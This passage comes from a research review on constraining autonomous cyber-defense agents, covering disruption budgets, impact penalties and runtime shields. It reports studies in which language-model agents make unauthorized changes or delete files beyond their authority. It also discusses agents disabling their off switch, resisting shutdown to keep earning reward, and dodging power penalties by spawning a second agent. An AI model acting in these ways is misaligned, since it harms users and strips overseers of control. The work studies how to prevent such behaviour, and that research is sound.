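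Another option is an extra penalty for acting against a machine that wasn't compromised. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) uses one in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The defender loses 1 point immediately for isolating a machine and 0.1 points for each later step. If the machine wasn't compromised, the defender loses another 10 points for what the researchers call "collateral disruption". The simulator can apply this penalty because it tracks which machines are compromised. On a real network, the owner may not learn whether a machine was compromised until days later, if ever.

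The recurring penalties are capped at 1.5 points per step, a limit reached once 15 machines are isolated. The largest test network had 1,010 machines, so the defender could keep hundreds of people offline for a long time and, after the initial penalties, lose no more points per step than if it had cut off 15.

Doppalapudi and colleagues also used a general-purpose language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to run the defense without training it for the task. It held the attacker's successful moves between machines to about 1% of steps on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines, whereas the reinforcement-learning defenders had to be retrained for each size. But the score, including the 10-point penalty, was used only to grade the language model's decisions, not to train it to spare bystanders.

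Language models can also set the rewards and penalties. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the reward values that experts had written for Cyberwheel and asked it to make the defender more "proactive". The experts had set a 20-point penalty for placing a decoy and none for waiting. The model's first version gave a 20-point reward for placing a decoy and a 5-point penalty for waiting. A second version, for a defender with limited resources, gave a 5-point penalty for either action.

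The researchers report that setting the rewards and penalties for actions this way can produce effective defenses. Decoys seldom harm bystanders, so the change carried little risk here. But a similar change to the penalty for isolation would reward the defender for cutting people off, and an owner who had asked only for a more proactive system might not notice.

Martinez and colleagues gave a language model a smaller role, using it only during training. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite periodically reviewed the defender's recent failures and recommended an action for each affected machine. The defender earned a bonus of at most 0.01 points per step for following the advice. In CAGE 2, training this way reduced the defender's losses from 21.5 to 17.9 points against the direct attacker and from 30.4 to 28.6 against the wandering one. When the model gave no advice about a newly compromised machine,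 the method recommended a restore, the most disruptive option.

### A budget that sets its own price

An owner may know how much disruption is tolerable without knowing what price would keep the defender within that amount. The constrained Markov decision process described earlier starts from the budget, and a method called Lagrangian training finds the price. The defender learns to maximize r − λ·c, where r is the reward for security, c is the disruption, and λ is the price of one unit of disruption. This price is the Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes, the training program updates it:

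λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C − d))

C is the average disruption in the latest batch, d is the budget, and η is a small number that controls how fast the penalty weight on disruption changes. The weight rises when the defender goes over budget and falls when it stays under, but it never drops below zero.

In the earlier office server example, isolating causes 15 units of disruption and throttling causes 6. Suppose the budget is 10, η is 0.01 and the price starts at 0. At first the defender isolates the server in every batch, which is 5 units over budget, so the price rises by 0.05 per batch. After 29 batches it reaches 1.45, just high enough to make throttling the better choice. Throttling is 4 units under budget, so the price drops to 1.41 and the defender goes back to isolating. From then on it isolates in four batches out of nine and throttles in the other five, which averages exactly 10 units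 of disruption per batch.

The defender stays within its disruption budget only on average, and only while the penalty for disruption keeps changing. If the designers freeze the defender during a batch in which it isolates, it will isolate every time and exceed its budget by 50%.

*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) applied Lagrangian training to CAGE 4. Each 500-step episode had a budget of 50 restores, 10 responses without visible evidence of an attack, and 20 firewall changes. Defenders trained only on the security score exceeded the restore budget in every episode, averaging between 311 and 430 restores.

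| Defender | Average restores per episode | Episodes over the budget of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the security score only | 355.4 | 100% |
| Simpler defender with budgets | 15.5 | 0.3% |
| More elaborate defender with budgets | 48.2 | 13.8% |

The elaborate defender averaged fewer than 50 restores, so it would meet a limit on the average, but it exceeded the budget in about one episode in seven. The simpler defender used less than a third of its budget and exceeded it in roughly two of 600 episodes. It also had a fallback for when its budget ran out, so the multiplier alone may not explain the result. Silva presents the method as a practical way to enforce budgets and does not claim to prove that the defender will stay within them.

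The budget also counts restores, not downtime, so restoring a laptop uses as much of the budget as restoring a server that a whole department depends on.

In other fields, the multiplier has sometimes failed badly. *Learning When to Act* (2026) used it to train controllers for simulated machines, with a violation budget of 0.01. The controller for a quadrotor drone broke the safety rule 35% of the time at its best point in training and 59% at the end. A runtime monitor that replaced unsafe actions allowed no violations, because it didn't depend on what the controller had learned.

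A defender trained for one budget may also behave badly under another. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes an extension in which the agent takes its remaining budget into account, so one trained agent can work with many budgets. That would suit an owner who tolerates less disruption on payday than on a Sunday, but the limit still applies to average disruption.

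### Changing priorities after training

Owners can also adjust a trained defender's choices while it runs, without retraining it. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested this in a modified version of CAGE 2. They added three critical servers for logins, the database and the front end that users see. They left these servers out of the ordinary score, so protecting them would compete with everything else the defender had learned to do.

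The operator chooses a priority. Confidentiality covers the login and database servers, integrity covers the login and front-end servers, and availability covers all three. At each step, a formula rates every action by how much it would immediately help the chosen priority and converts the ratings into probabilities. The system then mixes these with the trained defender's own probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) · π_trained(a) + α · π_priority(a)

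Here π(a) is the final probability of action a. Suppose the trained defender would restore the database server with probability 10% and the priority formula gives 60%. With α at 0.5, the final probability is 35%. With α at 0, the system uses only the trained defender's probabilities, and with α at 1, it uses only the formula's. An adaptive version sets α to 1 when the defender detects that an attack has hit one of the relevant servers, and to 0 otherwise.

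For comparison, the researchers trained other defenders with a bonus for actions that served the priority, a method called reward shaping. They used networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines and trained five defenders for each setting. They tested each defender over 100 episodes, which lasted 200 steps on the smallest network and 500 steps on the largest.

Their main measure, the alignment score, is the share of steps in which the defender chose an action that served the priority. Defenders trained with the largest bonus scored about 0.91 on the smallest network, but on the largest they scored 0.06 for confidentiality, 0.21 for integrity and 0.00 for availability. Run-time reweighting with α at 1 scored about 1.0 on every network, and the adaptive version scored 0.51–0.52. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus became too diluted to learn from as the number of possible actions grew from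 178 to 673. They didn't tune the learning settings for reward shaping, and doing so might improve its scores on large networks.

The alignment scores exaggerate the advantage of reweighting. With α at 1, a near-perfect score is almost guaranteed, because the same ratings determine both what the defender does and which actions count as correct. The score also credits protecting the chosen servers without directly measuring the disruption the defender causes. For example, restoring a compromised server counts as protecting it, even though the restoration takes the server offline.

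The results for the availability priority show that the alignment score is incomplete. The table also gives the resilience drop, a weighted measure of successful attacks on the three critical servers, where lower is better.

| Defender | Ordinary score, 16 machines | Resilience drop, 16 machines | Ordinary score, 61 machines | Resilience drop, 61 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | −3,199 | 0.61 | −9,248 | 0.63 |
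| Trained on the ordinary score | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
| Trained with the largest bonus | −1,146 | 0.01 | −2,938 | 0.61 |
| Reweighted, α = 1 | −5,492 | 0.09 | −47,764 | 0.08 |
| Adaptive | −1,842 | 0.08 | −17,074 | 0.08 |

The adaptive version protected the critical servers as well as full reweighting did, even though its alignment score was only half as high. On the small network, training with a bonus worked better than either. On the large one, both run-time methods protected the critical servers, but their ordinary scores were worse than that of a defender that did nothing. Restores explain little of this gap, since a defender with one action per step can lose at most 500 points to them in 500 steps. The rest must be damage that the attacker did elsewhere while the defender was protecting the critical servers.

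The adaptive version lost fewer points under other priorities. With confidentiality as the priority, it lost 4,332 points on the large network, less than half the loss from doing nothing. On the small network, when the attacker ignored the critical servers, the adaptive version lost 731 points, almost the same as the trained defender's 729. Its main weakness is delay, because it waits until an attack has hit a critical server.

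### Learned defenders and people on a more realistic network

These simulators leave out much of what causes false positives, such as people opening odd files and administrators logging in remotely. Jakob Nyberg and five colleagues built a more realistic test for *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. Their network had 37 virtual machines running Windows or Linux, with ordinary monitoring software. Simulated users sent emails, opened files and used internal websites, and a simulated administrator sometimes ran commands on other machines.

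An automated attacker then had two hours to break in. In one version it took the fastest path to the payroll server, and in the other it explored more widely. The defender could power off a machine or block its traffic to other parts of the network. Each measure added penalty points for as long as it stayed in force, with more points for machines whose availability was more important. The attacker's access to data added to the same penalty total.

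The researchers compared four automated defenders over 134 attacks. One did nothing, and a rule-based one responded to every alert its rules recognized. The researchers trained the other two with reinforcement learning in a simpler simulator, one with accurate alerts and the other with 1% of the signals wrong in each direction. Five people experienced in analyzing computer logs also did the task, three against the direct attacker and two against the exploring one. The table shows average costs with simulated users present, where lower is better.

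| Defender | Direct: attack | Direct: defense | Direct: total | Exploring: attack | Exploring: defense | Exploring: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Rule-based | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Learned, accurate alerts | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Learned, faulty alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |
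| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 |

The rule-based defender stopped most of the exploring attacker's damage, but its own disruption did almost as much harm as letting the attack run. The people had by far the lowest total against that attacker and handled false positives best. Against the direct attacker, even they did no better on average than doing nothing, and only one of the three outperformed inaction. That attacker compromised few valuable machines, so a defender could prevent little damage.

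The automated defenders did much more harm when ordinary users were present. Without users, the rule-based defender's total against the direct attacker was 4,721, about half the figure in the table. The users' normal work set off alerts, and the defender shut machines down in response. Attack costs also rose somewhat, perhaps because the attacker gained time while the defender dealt with false alarms.

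The defender that trained with faulty alerts waited in 94% of steps, compared with 85% for the one that trained with accurate alerts, and its total cost against the direct attacker was less than half as high. A defender trained only with accurate alerts does not learn that an alert can be false. But waiting more often did not work reliably against the exploring attacker, which sometimes got into the employees' computers, and total costs varied widely from one attack to the next.

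The ranking also depends on how the owner weighs disruption against attack damage. With users present, the better learned defender would beat doing nothing against the direct attacker only if attack damage counted about 3.4 times as much as it does now. Against the exploring attacker, it would still beat doing nothing if attack damage counted about a quarter less.

A test with five people on one network is too small to establish how much better humans are. The comparison was also uneven, because the people could look at the monitoring software's alerts directly, while the automated defenders received a simplified version. The researchers had designed that version to include most alerts, even if that meant more false alarms. Still, they concluded that their learned defenders were far from practical use because false alarms affected them so strongly.

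Some problems appeared only because the defenders were acting on working machines, and the cost function had no term for them. The researchers had planned to let the defenders delete user accounts, but the attacker mostly took over the main administrator account, and deleting that broke the machine. An early version of the blocking action also cut off the machine's connection to the monitoring system, so the defender could no longer see what was happening on that machine.

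## Penalizing side effects that nobody listed

All the limits described so far depend on someone naming the harm in advance. An impact measure instead penalizes an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives an example close to cyber defense, in which an agent that has to eliminate a computer virus should avoid deleting files unnecessarily. Ideally, the agent would do this without being told which files matter.

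### Baseline, deviation and weight

At each step, the agent receives its task reward r minus a penalty:

r − β · d(s, s′)

Here s is the actual state of the world and s′ is the baseline, the state that counts as "no change". The deviation d measures how far apart the two are, and the weight β sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

The weight on the penalty is meant to allow changes that the task requires. An agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, so the reward for the omelette should exceed the penalty for breaking them. Walking through a vase instead of around it saves only a few seconds, so the penalty should exceed the reward for the time saved. A flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid breaking either the eggs or the vase.

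Researchers mostly use three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

One simple way to measure deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But under this measure every irreversible action gets the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase can break 99 more without further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues designed relative reachability to fix this.

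### Relative reachability

Relative reachability measures how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and the maximum is over all the ways it could try. With γ at 0.9, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.9, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states y in the set S:

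d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

Suppose a security certificate can be installed, quarantined or deleted. The agent can switch it between installed and quarantined, and can delete it from either state, but can't recreate it once it's deleted. In the baseline, the certificate is installed.

| State | Reachability of "installed" | Of "quarantined" | Of "deleted" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
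| Installed (baseline) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Quarantined | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.63 |

Deletion costs 19 times as much as quarantine, although nobody told the agent that certificates matter.

The measure handles large amounts of damage less well. If there are many such certificates and γ is 1, deleting k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 1/3ᵏ. The first deletion adds 0.67, the second 0.22, and the tenth only about 0.00003. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value. That might help, but someone would again have to judge which things matter.

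### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each of them. It then pays a penalty for any action that changes those abilities:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

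Qᵢ(s, a) is the score the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The method divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) to keep it on a sensible scale, multiplies the result by a weight λ, and subtracts that from the task reward.

Suppose an agent has to free disk space on a server and has three auxiliary goals.

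| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Total change | Penalty at λ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Compress old logs | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Delete a shared folder | 9 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.20 |
| Take administrator rights | 14 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 0.27 |

If compressing and deleting free the same amount of space, the agent compresses the logs. This holds even if no auxiliary goal mentions the folder, as long as losing it would make some of those goals harder to achieve.

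Taking administrator rights gets the highest penalty even though it makes every goal easier, because the penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to achieve goals as well as losses. Turner and colleagues include gains because an agent that is about to be switched off can improve its prospects on nearly every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty that counts only losses would not apply to that.

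### Early results in toy worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms where the agent can move one square or stay put. Each episode lasted at most 20 steps, and AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals.

| Test | What the agent should do | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fail | Pass | Pass |
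| Damage | Reach a goal without bumping into a person | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Leave its off switch working | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Offset | Rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and not put it back | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Interference | Let a pallet travel on to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The failures mostly come from the choice of baseline and from whether the penalty counts gains. Relative reachability failed Correction because staying switched on doesn't reduce what the agent can reach. It failed Offset because this version used the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks. The agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to end the penalty. AUP with the inaction baseline failed Offset in the same way, and AUP with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability to pass all five tests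 if it used AUP's baseline and penalized gains.

The version of AUP that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error failed the Correction test. These results come from rooms with a few dozen states, so they mainly show which incentives each formula creates.

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much larger test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, die and disturb one another. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which a small neural network derived from random exploration. The agents earned rewards for building gray patterns or removing red cells. The side-effect score measured how much they disturbed green cells, which their reward ignored.

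| Task | Side effects, compared with PPO without a penalty | Task reward, compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP can work in a complicated world without necessarily making the agent worse at its task, but the benefit varies a lot. Agents with a cruder penalty, for any difference from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP agents in the second and third tasks. But they usually earned no reward in the last task, where the world changed by itself. The researchers tested the agents in the same worlds the agents had trained in, which probably made the tests easier.

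### Why a defender is an awkward case

In most of these tests, the world is fine if the agent does nothing. A defender exists because it isn't.

Suppose an office has three machines, A, B and C. An intruder on A is about to encrypt A and B, but won't touch C. In the inaction baseline, where the defender does nothing, A and B are lost and C keeps working. A two-sided penalty adds 1 for each machine whose condition differs from the baseline, for better or worse. A losses-only penalty adds 1 for each machine that works in the baseline but not in the actual outcome.

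| Response | Machines still working | Attack stopped? | Two-sided penalty | Losses-only penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | C | No | 0 | 0 |
| Block the intruder's connection | A, B, C | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| Isolate A | B, C | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Erase A and B | C | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Shut down all three | None | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The best response gets the highest two-sided penalty because saving two machines counts as two changes. If the defender earns 1 point for stopping the attack, it prefers to erase A and B itself at any positive penalty weight, since that stops the intruder and leaves the network as the attack would have. If it instead earns 1 point for each machine it saves, it blocks the connection when the weight is below 1. Above 1, it can do no better than letting the attack run.

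With the inaction baseline, the two-sided penalty continues for as long as the saved machines keep working. As the Offset test shows, a defender could collect its reward for blocking the intruder and then let the intruder back in to end the penalty. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by penalizing the rescue only once, but it still penalizes the defender for saving the machines.

The losses-only penalty looks much better because it doesn't penalize a good defense and it protects C, the machine that the attack would not have harmed. But it gives erasing A and B the same penalty as saving them, because their users would have lost them anyway. The task reward has to distinguish the two, so somebody still has to list that harm.

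Even this version assumes that everyone agrees which condition of a machine is the good one. Relative reachability doesn't assume this, and treats "encrypted" as one more state worth keeping within reach. If a machine would be permanently encrypted in the baseline and the defender saves it, the encrypted state is one step away, and its reachability falls from 1 to 0.9. This is why some agents in Krakovna and colleagues' vase test put the vase back even though their penalty counted only losses of reachability.

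Penalizing only losses suits a defender, but it does not stop the system from disabling its own off switch. A losses-only version of AUP failed the Correction test, which checks for this, so a designer would need another safeguard.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) argues that a bad outcome that would follow from the agent doing nothing isn't a side effect, because the agent didn't cause it. The paper's method rewards the agent for staying able to do possible future tasks, but only those that would still be possible if the agent had done nothing. In a world without chance events, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it doesn't protect machines that the attack would have destroyed.

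### Exempting the attacker

An obvious fix is to leave the attack out of the baseline, so that the defender compares the network with one that was never attacked. Another is to use a standard response as the baseline, such as isolating the first infected machine. The table gives the losses-only penalty for each baseline.

| Response | Baseline: defender does nothing | Baseline: no attack | Baseline: isolate A |
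|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Block the intruder's connection | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolate A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Erase A and B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Shut down all three | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Removing the attack from the baseline produces the ranking most owners would want, but the defender has to know which events belong to the attack. If it mistakes the approved data migration for ransomware, it removes the migration from the baseline. Stopping the migration then no longer counts as a change, so the penalty doesn't protect the migration when the owner needs it to.

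The defender could weight the exemption by its confidence in the alarm. If an alarm is 9% likely to be right, the defender would count 91% of the harm of cutting off the suspect. This weighting is sensible, but it is the same term, (1 − p)·C, that appears in the threshold formula for acting on an alarm, so the impact measure depends on the same detector, with the same errors, as every other limit on harm.

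Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest ruling out actions with high impact and low or very uncertain value. Their example is restraining someone who might be about to commit a crime, which they think a cautious AI should avoid because the impact is large and the benefit doubtful. Under this rule, a defensive AI would leave a suspect alone when the evidence is weak, but it could still respond drastically to a clear attack.

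The standard-response baseline has a similar weakness. If the alarm is false, the baseline still isolates A, so the defender can cut off A's innocent user without penalty. But the baseline does protect B and C from anything worse than the standard response. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that designing a safe default like this takes experts time and isn't always feasible.

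Judging an agent's side effects against a baseline of doing nothing can fail in systems that need continuous control. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment, so the agent can spill coffee all over the seats without penalty. Similarly, if "doing nothing" means that a firewall stops filtering traffic, almost anything the firewall does will look harmless by comparison.

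### Delayed harm and undoing

The stepwise baseline needs a way to count delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it shatters, the baseline already includes the broken vase. The usual fix is an inaction rollout, in which the agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing, and compares the result with a simulation in which it also skips the action.

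Simulating what happens if the agent does nothing after an action creates its own errors. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent judged this way could jump but couldn't plan its landing. Similarly, if a defender took a server offline for ten minutes to patch it, the server would stay offline in the simulation. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating what the agent actually plans to do next.

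Rollouts can also remove an agent's incentive to undo its own actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Under the stepwise penalty, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door later. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door. The researchers therefore recommend comparing with inaction from the beginning of the task, which would reward closing the door.

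But that baseline gives an agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. A defender should undo only some of its effects. Once the intruder has gone, it should lift a block on the office's email, but it shouldn't restore the intruder's access. Krakovna and colleagues would handle this by continuing to reward the agent while the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would then have a reason to resist shutdown, since it would keep earning rewards. They propose instead using a map of causes and effects, so that the agent could undo the steps it took to reach its goal but not the consequences of reaching it. This approach works best for tasks with a clear finish, which network defense rarely has.

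### Setting the weight

An agent causes side effects if the penalty weight λ is too low and stops working if λ is too high. In the gridworlds, AUP agents never reached their goal once λ exceeded 1. In SafeLife, agents became more cautious at λ = 0.5 and stopped moving at higher values.

A designer can start with a high penalty weight and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range in which an agent is both safe and useful may be narrow, so a single reduction could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. Naiff and Goel add that people may not notice when they have left the safe range, because some damage appears much later. This procedure is also riskier when the agent is a defender, because an overly cautious defender lets real attacks through.

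Changing the weight of a penalty can't fix it if it measures the wrong kind of change. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of its waste. The agent might choose a process that emits a little poison over one that emits a lot of oxygen. Similarly, a defensive AI penalized for the number of files it alters might reject a harmless update to 10,000 computers but delete the one file that a hospital needs.

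One response is for the system to ask a person about a high-penalty action instead of automatically rejecting it. Another, from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), is to treat the problem as a game in which the agent learns the true objective only later. Until then, the agent should choose actions that would do well on average across the objectives people might plausibly have. This explains why keeping options open is useful, but someone still has to choose the range of plausible objectives.

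### Harm that doesn't limit the agent

Relative reachability and AUP both measure what the agent itself can still do, which is a poor guide to what other people can do. A defender with administrator rights can suspend 18 accounts and restore them at any time. Suspending them barely changes its own options, so the penalty is close to zero, even though 18 people can't work. In the certificate example, the penalty for quarantine was only 0.03 because the agent could reverse it in one step. A user whose software no longer trusted any website would probably set the penalty much higher.

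The problem could get worse as agents become more capable. Naiff and Goel argue that a sufficiently powerful agent can change the world drastically and still keep all its options open. They also describe how an agent can get around a penalty on gaining power by creating a second agent to do what the penalty discourages, because the penalty covers only the first agent's abilities.

One alternative is to measure the world directly. Naiff and Goel discuss a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to track billions of features, from the air pressure in Dhaka to the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalize an agent if those features differ from what they would otherwise have been. An office network would need far fewer features, such as how many people can log in and how long their email takes to arrive. Another option is to calculate what other people or agents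 could still achieve. Either method seems better for a defender than measuring its own options, but tracking features misses effects on anything nobody measures, and calculating what others could achieve misses bystanders the defender doesn't know about.

### Side effects of language-model agents

Recent tests of language-model agents mostly don't use these formulas. Many tests instead specify what the user authorized and count any other change as a side effect. Like an impact measure, this can catch harms nobody thought to list. The tests below involve ordinary office work and programming, not defense.

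*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a client's complaint about a technical fault. Four of the models replied but also added a comment to a linked ticket, which nobody had requested. Of the 2,211 runs, 15.2% included an unauthorized change, and in about half of those runs people outside the organization could see it. Rates ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks.

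Much of the unauthorized behavior came from unclear requests, such as an instruction to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The models acted without asking in 38.8% of those runs. On clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. The test checks only whether a change was authorized, so an unnecessary comment counts as much as a canceled meeting. Three reviewers also disagreed about what the user had authorized, with no clear majority on 28 of the 106 changes they reviewed.

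*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models completed 95.1% of 150 programming tasks, but in 58.2% they succeeded while causing a specified harm. In one task, the agent had to write a script that merged one file into another and could safely be run twice. The agent made the script safe to rerun by emptying the source file. The researchers chose these tasks because earlier agents had caused harm on them, so 58.2% isn't an estimate of how often such harm occurs in normal use. The result does suggest that stronger models still make many of the same mistakes.

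How often an agent exceeds its authority depends heavily on its instructions and the software around the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) reports about 7,500 runs of four agent products in 500 scenarios. When asked to tidy a folder, three of the four deleted an old file that held the only copy of some working passwords. In paired tests, Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt spelled out what it could touch, but did so in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that passage. Agents exceeded their authority in 5.4–27.7% of runs in products that let them act freely, compared with 0.2–4.5% in one that asked before continuing. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

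More reasoning doesn't seem to reliably keep models within their authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), four models exceeded their authority in 19.2% of delegated tasks, and greater reasoning effort had no consistent effect. Ordinary task pressures led to more overstepping than malicious instructions did.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also tested an instruction to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named. Across three models, the instruction cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% but lowered the share of tasks completed by 13–17 percentage points. For a defensive system, some of the unfinished tasks would be responses to attacks, which would continue while the system waited for an answer.

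Exact permissions may avoid that drawback. *OverAct* (2026) found that a precise list of permitted tools sharply reduced unnecessary actions without lowering task completion. But its lists contained what each request needed, which can be worked out when someone has already said what they want, such as a bank balance. The owner of a defensive system has to write its permissions before anyone knows what the attack will be.

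## Verifying that a defender stays within its limit

Whether a defender is safe depends on three separate claims, and evidence for one of them rarely supports the others.

| Claim | How it can fail | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit covers the harm that matters | A budget counts restores but not hours of lost service | Incident reviews and advice from the people affected |
| The system obeys the limit in a model | A trained defender exceeds its budget in one episode in seven | Proofs, runtime monitors and simulated tests |
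| The model matches the world | A dependency map leaves out a blood-testing machine | Field measurements and trials on working equipment |

A model here is a simplified description of the network or airspace, on paper or in a simulator. The US Air Force Research Laboratory tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the three checks validation, verification and model validation. It warns that guarantees derived from a model no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from that model.

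### Checking each action before it takes effect

Training can make harmful actions rare, but it can't rule them out. A runtime monitor checks each of the defender's actions before it reaches the network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the version that reinforcement-learning researchers now call a shield.

Take the clinic with two records servers, A and B, and a rule that at least one of them must always be running. An alarm about A would set off these steps:

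1. The defender ranks its options: isolate A, suspend the suspicious account, or wait.
2. The monitor reads the state of the network and finds that B is down for maintenance.
3. It uses its model to work out where each option leads. Isolating A would leave the clinic without records.
4. It strikes out that option and carries out the best one left, suspending the account.
5. It records the new state and waits for the defender's next choice.

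A monitor can also act earlier, by offering the defender only permitted actions. Correcting the defender's choice afterward has the advantage of working on a defender that is already trained and has no information about the monitor. But a defender trained behind such a monitor may never learn to avoid the forbidden actions, so the owner can't remove the monitor later.

Checking only the next step isn't enough. Suppose B is running now but will go down for maintenance in ten minutes, and reconnecting A takes an hour. Isolating A doesn't break the rule at first, but nothing the defender does afterward can prevent the outage. Alshiekh and colleagues find such situations in advance by treating the environment as the opponent in a game. They mark every state that breaks the rule, then every state from which the opponent can force a violation, and repeat the second step until there are no more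 states to mark. The shield allows any action that can't lead to a marked state.

One example is a shield for a 100-liter water tank whose inlet valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because up to 6 liters could flow in before the valve closes.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that a shielded system never breaks the rule as long as the world behaves as the model allows, and that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some world the model allows. Both results depend on the model. If the clinic's model assumes server B never crashes, the shield lets the defender isolate A, and if B then crashes, the records go offline. If the model allows B to crash at any moment, the shield never lets the defender isolate A.

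### Building a shield from data

Servers crash occasionally, so an owner may prefer to limit the probability of an outage. Engineers have to estimate the crash rates needed to do this. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use sampled data to calculate a range for each unknown probability, then build a shield based on the worst value in every range.

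In the clinic, suppose the owner accepts a 1% chance that isolating A for an hour will leave no records server running. Engineers have watched B for 100 hours without a crash. The 95% interval that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use for B's crash rate runs up to 3.6% per hour, so the shield blocks the isolation, even though the observed rate of zero would permit it. After 1,000 hours without a crash, the top of the interval falls to 0.37% and the shield allows the isolation.

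The researchers tried this in variants of three small simulated tasks, including a Pacman game. Their robust shields met the required safety level, while shields built on simple estimates often missed it when data was scarce. The robust shields earned less reward with few samples, and sometimes the ranges were too wide to build a shield.

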